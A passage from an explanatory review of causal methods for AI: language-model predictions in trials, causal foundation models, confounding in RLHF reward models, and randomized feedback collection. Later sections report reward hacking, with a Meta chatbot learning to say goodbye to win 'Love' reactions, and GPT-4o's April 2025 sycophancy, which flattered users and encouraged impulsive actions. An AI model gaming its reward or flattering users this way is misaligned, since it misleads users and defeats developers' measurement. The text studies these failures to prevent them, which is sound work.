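| Default option for green energy | 600 | 16% | Arbour and colleagues |
| Algebra curriculum | 19,053 | 3% | Lowe and colleagues |
| Default option for organ donation | 600 | 2% | Arbour and colleagues |
| Marketing email | 42,613 | 1% | Arbour and colleagues |
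| Search ranking | 5,000 | 1% | Arbour and colleagues |
| Assignment of judges and reoffending | 1,003 | None | Lowe and colleagues |

Language models helped most when they could read text that an ordinary regression can't use. The papers' abstracts contained much more information about future citations than the four features the original study recorded. For the marketing email, a simple regression on eight recorded features gained 3%, more than the language model did. In the search experiment, using only each user's past conversions gained 18%, and adding the language model gained only about 1% more.

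The estimate for *Science* may be biased. The papers appeared in 2007, so the language model might have learned from its training data how often people cited them, and those citation counts could include the effect of free access. Lowe and colleagues found that scores for qualities such as writing and impact improved precision more than direct guesses about citations, and that the model rarely recognized where the papers had appeared. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. A trial whose results are not yet public would avoid the problem.

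A similar problem arises when researchers include examples from the trial in the model's prompt, because the predictions then depend on other participants' outcomes. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, found in simulations that using such predictions as ordinary control variables biased the estimated effect. Their method, CALM, averages predictions over many random sets of examples, then estimates its adjustments on some participants and applies them to others. It also removes the part of each prediction that the recorded features already account for, and gives the rest more weight in groups where it is informative. They prove that, in large samples, CALM causes no bias and never reduces precision.

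Ruan and colleagues applied CALM to a trial of smartphone apps for depression, in which participants had written about why they enrolled. The confidence intervals became narrower, and the effect among Hispanic women was significant, which it had not been with standard methods. One significant result among several subgroups could still be due to chance.

Even good predictions can replace only part of a trial. Halving the number of participants needed would require a correlation of about 0.7 between predictions and outcomes, but the highest in the experiments by Arbour and colleagues was 0.4. Prediction-powered inference also can't be used without randomized data, because random assignment removes the model's bias.

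### Causal foundation models

A causal foundation model is a neural network that estimates effects in a new dataset without further training. The user gives it a table of features, actions and outcomes, and it returns predicted effects for new cases. Developers train it on simulated tables because it can't learn this task from real ones, which never contain both potential outcomes for the same case.

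Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describe the training loop of their model, CausalFM. The developer first draws a random simulator, a set of equations that generates features, actions and outcomes. Running it normally produces a table D of observational data, in which the simulated decision-maker chooses the actions. The developer then sets the action from outside, once to 1 and once to 0, and records the difference in outcomes for some test cases. The network receives D and the features x of a test case, and training minimizes

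−log q(Y(1) − Y(0) | x, D),

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct difference. The developer repeats this with a new simulator each time. The network gradually learns to infer from a table which simulators could have produced it, and what those simulators imply about the effect. Training CausalFM takes about a day on a single graphics processor.

*Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (Stith, Barath and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to doses, prices and other actions that vary in amount. Its simulator uses three random neural networks to generate the features, the dose and the outcome. During training, the model predicts the average outcome at randomly chosen doses, so it learns to predict a whole dose-response curve for each case. Some features influence both the dose and the outcome, but they are always included in the model's inputs, so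 the training data never contain a hidden confounder.

### Which simulated worlds should a model learn from?

The simulators determine what the model assumes about confounding. Do-PFN, which Robertson and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one network on many kinds of causal problem, including some in which the data don't determine the effect. CausalFM instead has separate versions for different situations, such as when the records include every confounder or when they include a valid instrument, and the user chooses between them.

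Ma and colleagues argue that a model trained on a mixture of simulators like Do-PFN's may never converge to the right answer. In the earlier example, two hospitals have identical records, but the treatment raises recovery by 15 points at one and lowers it by 12 at the other. If the training data contain three simulators like the first hospital for every one like the second, the network's average prediction will be about 8 points, which is wrong for both hospitals however many records the network receives. Ma and colleagues prove that, except where such errors cancel out, a model can converge to the right effect only if its training excludes simulators that violate the assumptions identifying that effect.

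But this guarantee applies only if the user's assumptions are true. A CausalFM model trained on simulators without hidden confounders would predict −12 points for both hospitals, which is right only for the second, and it would become more confident as the records grew. A network trained on both kinds of hospital could at least indicate that either effect is possible. Ma and colleagues leave users to choose the assumptions based on their knowledge of the subject, and recommend sensitivity analysis if the assumptions are in doubt.

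Their benchmarks measure the typical error in predicted effects, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Ten simulated datasets | Job-training data with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| CausalFM | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Do-PFN | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| CausalPFN, a similar model | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| X-learner | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| T-learner | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| S-learner | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Without retraining, the foundation models did about as well as the best conventional methods on the simulated datasets and better on the job-training data. The differences among the three foundation models were small compared with the variation between runs. On data with hidden confounders and an instrument, CausalFM had an error of 0.42 and Deep IV had an error of 0.43. Do-PFN, which isn't told which variable is the instrument, had an error of 0.52.

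These results do not show how well the models would predict the outcome of a real trial. The job-training data are LaLonde's, but the researchers replaced the real earnings with simulated outcomes so they would know every effect. Stith, Barath and colleagues also evaluate their dose model on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Such benchmarks can show that a network has learned to calculate effects efficiently when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in hospital records.

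In *Causal Foundation Models*, a practical introduction to the field, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) acknowledge that the assumption of no hidden confounding still can't be tested. The model's stated uncertainty doesn't help, because it covers only the possibilities in the training simulations. LaLonde's original data would allow a more demanding test. A developer could give the model data on the trainees and a survey comparison group, including their real earnings, and compare the predicted effect with the experimental one. Users who have a small trial of their own question can also use experimental grounding, taking the first estimate from a foundation model and correcting it with the trial.

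## What do reward models learn from preference data?

Chatbot developers rarely have an outcome as clear as a patient's recovery, so they ask people which of two responses is better and train a reward model on the answers. The reward model scores any response, and the developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training keeps changing the chatbot's responses to raise their scores, so the scores need to predict what people would think of the changed responses. This is a prediction about the effect of an intervention, but most preference data are observational.

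### Training on pairwise choices

The usual starting point is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a rater sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that

P(the rater prefers y₁) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here r is the score. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 point wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points wins 88%. Developers usually build r from a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of

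−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

The developer then trains the chatbot π to maximize its average score minus a penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref), which grows as the chatbot moves away from its starting version, π_ref. The penalty limits how much the chatbot can exploit errors in the scores, but it doesn't correct those errors.

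*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes preference data in causal terms. The pair of responses is the action, the rater's choice is the outcome, and the prompt and the rater's aims are possible confounders. Comparing responses in pairs removes some of the confounding, because both responses have the same prompt and the same rater, so an easy question or a generous rater can't favour either one. Some confounding remains because features of responses are correlated, as when a stronger model also writes longer answers, and because people with different aims write different prompts.

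### Confounded comparisons and swayed raters

A reward model can overvalue length for two reasons. The data may exaggerate the effect of length on ratings, or length may actually raise ratings when it shouldn't.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, each with one long answer and one short one. A stronger model wrote most of the long answers, so in 600 pairs only the long answer is correct, in 200 only the short one is, and in 200 they are equally good. When only one answer is correct, careful raters choose it 85% of the time, and when the answers are equally good, they pick at random. They choose the long answer in 640 pairs, although length doesn't influence them. Length does influence other raters, adding 10 percentage points to their chance of choosing the long answer in each pair, so they choose it in 740 pairs.

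To randomize length, the developer could start with two short answers and flip a coin to decide which one an editor expands. The editor would lengthen that answer without making it more or less correct. The long answer would then be the only correct one in 400 pairs, and the short answer would be the only correct one in another 400.

| Long answer wins | Careful raters | Raters swayed by length |
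|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 64% | 74% |
| Length randomized | 50% | 60% |

Randomization removes the 14 points that come from confounding but leaves the other 10, because length does raise these ratings. A reward model trained on randomized comparisons from raters swayed by length would correctly predict that padding an answer makes people prefer it, and the chatbot would learn to pad. To prevent this, the developer needs a different target, such as ratings from people who have checked the facts.

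A reward model whose only input was length would give long answers a bonus of 1.05 points after training on the swayed raters' original choices, and 0.41 points after training on their randomized ones. A real reward model also receives the text, but it can measure length far more easily than correctness. Correctness therefore acts partly like an unrecorded variable, as severity did in the earlier hospital example.

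As with the hospital's records, collecting more of the same comparisons would cure neither fault.

Research on reward models often treats the two faults as one. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws a causal diagram in which features such as length directly affect people's choices, which describes swayed raters. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious features as ones that have no causal effect on human labels, which describes confounding. The distinction matters because a developer can measure and remove confounding without deciding what makes a response good, but has to decide that before calling raters swayed, since extra length might also contain a useful explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that by "true" causality they mean what the user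 believes to be true.

### When a rater's aims shape the prompt

Confounding can also come from the people who write the prompts. Suppose half of a company's raters want help with a task, and the other half are testing whether the chatbot is safe. Whatever the prompt, the help-seekers prefer a full answer to a cautious one 80% of the time, and the testers do 20% of the time. But each rater writes the prompts they rate. Nine in ten of the help-seekers' prompts are everyday requests and the rest sound dangerous, while the proportions are reversed for the testers.

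| Prompt | Share written by help-seekers | Full answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday request | 90% | 74% |
| Sounds dangerous | 10% | 26% |

A reward model trained without information about the raters' aims will learn that dangerous-sounding prompts make people less likely to prefer full answers, even though the prompt doesn't affect anyone's preference in this example. If a nurse who wants help asks about the lethal dose of a drug, she has an 80% chance of preferring the full answer, but the model predicts 26%. Held-out comparisons from the same raters won't reveal the error. The company may still want the chatbot to be cautious with such questions, but these data give no evidence that the people asking them want caution.

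If the company assigned prompts to raters at random, the full answer would win 50% of comparisons for both kinds of prompt. This is the right average, but it doesn't show that the two groups disagree. The company would do better to record each rater's aim and give it to the reward model, which could then learn the 80% and 20% figures even from the original data. This requires overlap, which here means that some help-seekers write dangerous-sounding prompts. With 1,000 comparisons from each group, the company has 100 such cases, enough to estimate the 80% figure with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

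### Rewriting the responses

A developer can also break the link between features by editing responses. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one attribute, changing as little else as possible. Their method, Crome, adds the original and the rewrite to the training data as a new pair, with the better version marked as preferred.

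Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should not prefer one for its length or style. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0. In the example, adding 1,000 ties to the 1,000 original comparisons by swayed raters would reduce the length-only model's bonus from 1.05 points to 0.49. But a more flexible model could satisfy the ties by ignoring length only when an answer is off-topic, and keep its bias everywhere else.

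Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, as the base, one version of Crome was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for a standard reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The gain over the standard model was largest on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1%. Across six combinations of base model and training method, Crome's overall advantage over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points, though it did slightly worse on ordinary chat in five of the six.

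A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the text in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, none of which it had trained on. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unaltered text, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead over RRM on the altered text was already present on the unaltered text.

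In another test, a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates. When N was 4, GPT-4, as the judge, preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the standard model's in 14%. When N was 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. The rest were ties, and excluding them, Crome won 67% of the time at both values of N, so its advantage lasted but did not grow. An automated judge may also share some of the biases under test, since Frauen and colleagues list a preference for wordy answers among the known faults of such judges.

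The labels on Crome's new pairs come from the change the language model was meant to make, not from human raters. Crome can therefore counteract raters being swayed by irrelevant features, as well as confounding, but only if the language model is more accurate about quality than the raters are. The edits are also imperfect experiments, because making an answer clearer often makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and use the ties to compensate, but their main theorem assumes that editing a quality attribute leaves the irrelevant features unchanged.

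### Penalizing a feature

Wang and colleagues leave the responses alone and change the training loss. They sort responses into bins by a feature such as length, and add a penalty if the scores are distributed differently between bins:

preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. A larger λ makes the reward model treat long and short responses more alike.

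To test the method, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a chatbot with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. The chatbot trained with the standard reward model used the phrase in all 50 responses for 92.7% of prompts. A penalty applied to all responses together reduced that share to 62.6%, and a penalty applied separately within the preferred and the rejected responses reduced it to 19.8%.

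The gap is likely due in part to the phrase going with better answers in these data: 80% of the responses that contained it were preferred, compared with 20% of those without it. Perfectly accurate scores would therefore differ between responses with and without the phrase, and a penalty on all responses together would discourage that difference. Among the preferred responses alone, accurate scores need not differ. But applying the penalty separately is not always better. When Wang and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the separate penalty reduced average accuracy from 74% to 59%, while the penalty on all reviews together raised it to 88%.

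The planted phrase tests only for confounding, because it appeared alongside good answers by design and did not need to influence the raters. In principle, the penalty should also work when a feature sways raters, since it does not depend on why the feature correlates with the ratings. For the same reason, it would suppress a feature that deserves its high ratings.

### Separating the representation

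Yang and colleagues try to avoid choosing a feature. Their method, CausalRM, takes the list of numbers that a language model computes for a prompt and response, and splits the information in it into two parts. Only the first part determines the score, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the main network is trained to prevent this. The main network must also keep enough information in the two parts together to reconstruct the original numbers, so it can't discard whatever would predict preferences.

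The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and with GoalRM, an earlier method. The first three rows use datasets unlike the training data. For the last row, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, and to a random 30% of all test responses.

| | Standard | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue comparisons ranked correctly | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
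| Mathematics comparisons ranked correctly | 83.0% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Mathematics problems solved after RLHF | 83.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy lost because of the planted phrase | 11.4 points | 8.9 points | 1.7 points |

The last result is impressive but hard to explain. A model that used only the phrase, and guessed when the phrase didn't help, would rank 80% of the altered training pairs correctly. CausalRM ranks only about 72% of comparable pairs correctly without the phrase, so the training loss strongly favors using it. The second network also favors using the phrase, because it drives anything that predicts preferences out of the part that the score ignores. Nothing in the training data marks the phrase as irrelevant. The method may help in some way that its causal argument doesn't capture, but a test with one planted phrase is not enough to show that it would ignore other misleading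 features.

### Asking raters for their reasons

A choice between two responses contains very little information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a paper on robots, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore also ask raters to explain their choices. If a rater always sees a large red box and a small blue one and prefers the robot to pick up the red one, the reward model can't learn from those choices whether size or colour matters. If the rater adds "because it picks up the large box", the model can learn that size matters.

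A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and another network turns the robot's behaviour into a vector φ. The method, ReCouPLe, then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Training requires the first part to account for the rater's choice. One version also trains the remainder to give both options the same score. If ψ represents size, the model has to account for the choice by size, and colour can't contribute.

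In simulated tasks, some with the colours swapped after training, ReCouPLe predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the baselines. Robots trained with it did up to twice as well on new tasks. Reasons should help with confounding in chatbots too, but they help less when raters are swayed. Someone who likes a flattering answer will probably say that it was clear or thorough, and the reward model would then attribute the preference to clarity instead of flattery.

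### Weights and instruments

Developers can also apply the general methods for logged data. An early example, causal preference optimization from 2024, learns from single texts with numerical ratings instead of from pairs. It uses the inverse-propensity estimate and treats each text as an action. The weights can become very large because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the new language model is 5% more likely than the original source to choose each of 100 words, the text gets a weight of about 130. Such large weights make the estimate noisy, and a doubly robust version of the method reduces this noise.

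In 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed a doubly robust method for pairwise choices, similar to that of Frauen and colleagues. It estimates the win rate, the share of comparisons that a new chatbot would win. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate doesn't assume that a single score can rank all responses. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair, but the win rate is still well defined. The propensities are also easier to get right than in a hospital, because a language model's developer can calculate the exact probability of each response. But these probabilities don't correct for hidden differences between the people who rated the responses and those who didn't.

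To handle hidden confounders, Frauen and colleagues point to an instrumental-variable framework that Xia and colleagues proposed in 2024. The exclusion condition is hard to satisfy here, as it was for the system prompt that encourages friendliness, because almost any change to a chatbot alters several features of its responses.

None of these methods corrects for raters whose judgments are swayed by things like flattery. If raters prefer flattering responses, even perfect weights or a perfect instrument would only give the developer an accurate measure of that preference.

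### Does someone have to name the bad features?

Yang and colleagues object that most earlier methods work only on features researchers name in advance, while a chatbot in training can exploit any feature that raises its score. A developer who penalizes length may get a chatbot that uses more headings or sounds more confident. The planted-phrase test of the penalty can't answer this objection, because Wang and colleagues knew which phrase to penalize.

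Srivastava and colleagues reply that the good features are easier to name because there are fewer of them. In their theory, the error grows with the number of quality attributes but only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant ones. Crome's results on the 21 kinds of altered text are the best evidence for this claim, since nobody specified those changes for Crome in advance. But if the language model leaves an attribute off its list, Crome creates no pairs that train the reward model to value it. Hwang and colleagues have the rater name the features anew for each choice. CausalRM does not require anyone to name features, so it has no stated basis for deciding which predictive features to ignore.

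It may be possible to deal with confounding without naming the confounding features, because careful raters' choices would reveal which features matter if the features varied independently. This doesn't work when the raters themselves are swayed by something like flattery. People who prefer flattery and people who have good reasons for liking the same responses can make identical choices, so somebody has to decide that flattery should not count.

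## How can human feedback be randomized as it is collected?

Preference data become confounded when people or algorithms decide who judges which response. A developer can leave several of those decisions to chance.

| What chance decides | Bias this removes |
|---|---|
| Which model answers a prompt | One model gets easier prompts or more generous users |
| Which of several responses the user sees | The system tailors responses to users who would have given different ratings anyway |
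| Which response comes first on the page | Raters favour one position |
| Which rater judges a response | Raters with different aims judge different prompts |
| Which users get a request for a rating | People with strong feelings volunteer most of the ratings |

The order in which raters see the answers is the easiest thing to randomize. Suppose raters pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If a new model's answers always came first, the model would seem to beat an equally good old one by 60 to 40. If a coin flip decides the order, each model wins half the time. Raters still favour the first answer, so any single comparison is as unreliable as before, but the errors cancel on average. The developer can also measure the advantage of coming first and give the reward model each answer's position as an input.

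A developer can compare two models without showing anyone two answers. Athey and colleagues suggest sending each prompt to both models, showing the user one answer chosen at random, and asking the user to rate it. This suits long answers and conversations, because few people would read two versions of them. But it compares whole models, and developers often want to know which features of a response people value.

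### Logging the reply nobody saw

Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so a user who sends a prompt could have received a different reply. Athey and colleagues use this to turn each ordinary conversation into an experiment on one user. For each exchange, the developer saves a second reply that the system could have shown, along with the relative probability of showing each reply. Nobody rates the second reply, but comparing it with the reply shown identifies the users for whom chance decided whether the reply they saw had a particular feature.

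Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies to every message and flips a coin to decide which one to show. The developer wants to know whether a friendly tone makes users more satisfied. Assume for now that every user reports whether they are satisfied. Half of the 2,000 exchanges are casual chats and half are technical questions, but nobody records which. Drafts are friendly 80% of the time in casual chats and 20% of the time for technical questions. A friendly tone raises the share of satisfied users from 70% to 80% in casual chats and leaves it at 50% for technical questions.

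| Reply shown | Reply not shown | Exchanges | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Friendly | 680 | 532 (78%) |
| Friendly | Plain | 320 | 208 (65%) |
| Plain | Friendly | 320 | 192 (60%) |
| Plain | Plain | 680 | 348 (51%) |

If we ignore the unseen replies, 74% of users who got a friendly reply were satisfied, compared with 54% of the others. Most of this 20-point gap exists because casual chats tend to get friendly replies and go well anyway. The two middle rows contain the same mix of casual and technical exchanges, because a coin flip alone decided which of the two rows each exchange went in. The difference between them is 5 points, the true average effect, and the developer didn't need to know which exchanges were casual or technical to find it.

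In general, the estimate is

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ sᵢ · Yᵢ / Pᵢ,

where the sum covers the n exchanges with one friendly and one plain draft. Yᵢ is the outcome, sᵢ is +1 if the user saw the friendly draft and −1 if the user saw the plain one, and Pᵢ is the probability that the system would show the draft it did show. This is inverse-propensity weighting within each pair. With a fair coin, every satisfied user counts as 2, and the formula gives (2 × 208 − 2 × 192)/640, or 5 points.

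The analyst has to leave out pairs of the same kind, because counting them as zeros would dilute the estimate to 1.6 points. Comparing the top row with the bottom one would give 27 points, because those rows contain different kinds of exchange.

The unseen replies also provide a placebo test. Among users who saw a friendly reply, 78% were satisfied when the unseen draft was also friendly, and 65% when it was plain. The unseen draft can't have caused this 13-point difference, so the difference suggests that a simple comparison of the replies users saw would be confounded.

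A developer can obtain the second reply by running the model again on the same prompt. Athey and colleagues suggest calculating Pᵢ from the probabilities that some providers report for each text, by dividing the probability of the reply shown by the sum of the two. This is correct if the system first fixes the pair and then chooses between the replies in those proportions. But if the replies are independent draws from the same model, each was equally likely to be drawn first and shown, so Pᵢ is one half regardless of the texts' probabilities. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, a friendly one that it gives 80% of the time and a plain one, and both satisfy 60% of users. Weights based on 80% and 20% would give an estimated effect of −112 percentage points for the friendly reply compared with the plain one, when the true effect is zero.

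A developer that saved the prompts but no second replies can still rerun the model later. To find the weight for a friendly reply, the analyst reruns the prompt until r friendly replies have appeared, then divides the number of runs by r. Athey and colleagues show that this ratio averages exactly 1 divided by the probability of a friendly reply. The analysis can then use every exchange in which both kinds of reply were reasonably likely. The reruns must use the original model version and settings. The analyst can check for a mismatch by comparing the reruns with the original replies. If reruns of a group of prompts are friendly 80% of the time, about 80% of the original replies should have been friendly too.

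The 5-point gain includes the effect of friendliness and of whatever accompanies it. If this chatbot's friendly drafts also tend to be longer, some of the gain may come from length. The paper's example is a language model that writes pitches asking people to approve a loan. Its more concrete pitches may also tell more of a story or appeal more to guilt.

The combined effect of friendliness and length is the right one for some decisions, such as whether to always show the friendlier of the two drafts. Doing so would raise satisfaction in the mixed pairs from 62.5% to 65%, or by 0.8 points over all exchanges. But an instruction to "be friendly" might make replies friendlier without making them longer, and then the effect could differ. To estimate the effect of friendliness alone, the analyst can use only pairs that differ in friendliness but not in length, if the model produces any.

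The method takes fewer resources than a purpose-built experiment, but mixed pairs may be rare. In the example, the estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 29,000 exchanges, which is few for a popular chatbot. So far the support for the method consists of proofs and a worked mathematical example, not results from a deployed system.

### Training on clicks

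Advertising platforms collect a great deal of feedback on text in the form of clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people click. Advertisers had long been able to submit several versions of an ad's text. From these versions, the team built about 7 million pairs that had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in the main text. It marked the text with the higher click rate as preferred, trained a reward model on the pairs, and used the reward model's scores to train AdLlama.

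The team then randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama or to a model trained only to imitate well-written advertisements. Over ten weeks in 2024, AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The trial measured the effect of giving advertisers the tool, which includes more than the effect of its wording. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text, so some of the extra clicks may have come from Meta's system having more versions to choose from.

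In Jiang and colleagues' training data, the two advertisements in a pair may have been seen by different kinds of people. The texts came from a tool that "automatically tests and optimizes" the versions, and Meta's delivery system shows each advertisement to the users it expects to respond. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless attribute differences in click rates within a pair directly to the text, because everything else about the advertisement was the same.

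*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains how this can distort or even reverse a comparison. In its example, a landscaper tests one advertisement about attractive gardens and another about saving water. Nature lovers are more likely than other people to click on either, and everyone is more likely to click on the gardens one. Because hardly anyone else clicks on the water one, the platform shows it mostly to nature lovers, which can make it look like the more effective advertisement.

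| | Click rate, nature lovers | Click rate, others | Share of views by nature lovers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive gardens | 5% | 2% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Saving water | 4% | 1% | 80% | 3.4% |

A reward model trained on this pair would learn that the text about saving water is better. If both texts had gone to an equal mix of users, the click rates would have been 3.5% for the text about attractive gardens and 2.5% for the one about saving water.

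This pattern, called divergent delivery, is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms. Meta randomly decides which users are eligible to see each version, but its algorithms choose which of those users see it. The researchers compared the audiences on 86 features, including age and the numbers that Meta uses to summarize each user's interests. The audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of the comparisons. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, 0.16% of the comparisons differed by that much. In those tests, the control group goes through the same delivery process, but the system removes the advertisement just before it would appear.

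Most of the researchers work for Meta, and they describe divergent delivery as intentional. This makes sense because an advertiser who will keep using the same algorithms wants to know how each version performs with the audience those algorithms select. A reward model is different because it scores the text without information about who will see it.

It is unclear how much this affected AdLlama. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests where both versions had identical settings, including the budget, the bidding and where on Meta's platforms the advertisement could appear. AdLlama's pairs shared some of these settings, so their audiences may have differed less than usual. But tests with identical settings are rare, and the researchers had only 21, including one they designed themselves.

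The pairs were also noisy, because a text needed only 2,000 views to be included. With that many views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.3% would get fewer clicks than one with 3.1% more than a third of the time. This may help explain why the reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs. AdLlama's success in the trial shows that a reward model can be useful despite weak and possibly confounded data. Meta could improve the data by letting the delivery system choose the user first and then choosing the text at random for a small share of views.

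### Training on "Love" reactions

Meta has also trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They trained the chatbot on this model's score combined with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed in how much weight the "Love" score had in training.

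| | No weight | Moderate weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "Love" reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages. The result for the moderate version is less certain than its p-value of 0.03 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when many may have come from the same users.

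The goodbyes are a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every reply, and one trained version answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and ending the conversation. Users often give a "Love" reaction as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The end of a conversation is therefore a confounder, because it leads to both goodbyes and reactions. The reward model may have learned to score goodbyes highly because of reactions that users would have given anyway.

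The randomized test shows that the trained versions got more reactions overall, but not why. The replies also became more cheerful, which may account for most of the gain. Logging a second possible reply would let Meta find exchanges where only one of the two said goodbye, and compare the reactions.

Han and colleagues also report that the reward model's average scores for ten earlier chatbots correlated at 0.95 with the rates of "Love" reactions in live tests. They propose using the score to help decide which models to release. But none of those ten was trained directly on "Love" reactions. A score that ranks ordinary chatbots well can become misleading once a chatbot learns to exploit it, so each new version still needs a randomized test.

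### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a randomized test can't protect a developer who measures the wrong outcome. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

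The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, so the problem may have come from the combination. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users. In such tests, it records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and how much people use the product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from users. It later called the decision "the wrong call" and wrote that its A/B tests "didn't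 have the right signals".

People may well have preferred the new model in the short term, as the A/B test indicated, since flattery can raise ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a day after the rollback began, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. A developer can still use the random assignment to measure other outcomes. For example, it could give careful raters a sample of conversations from each group, without revealing which model was used, and ask whether the advice was sound.

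### Users who don't give ratings

Most users never give feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a language model to classify 10,000 messages that users sent after a chatbot's reply. About 82% contained no feedback on the reply, 17% contained negative feedback and 1% contained positive feedback. On Meta's chatbot, only about one message in 1,000 gets a "Love" reaction. Han and colleagues label all the others 0, which treats a user who was delighted but didn't react the same as one who was annoyed.

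User ratings can be biased even in an A/B test, because a new model may change who gives them. Suppose two models each serve 10,000 users and satisfy 70% of them. With the old model, 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, giving 70 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down. The new model ends its replies with a cheerful farewell, which raises the share of satisfied users who leave a rating to 2% and doesn't affect dissatisfied users. It gets 140 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down, so its approval is 48%, compared with 32% for the old model, although it satisfies no more users.

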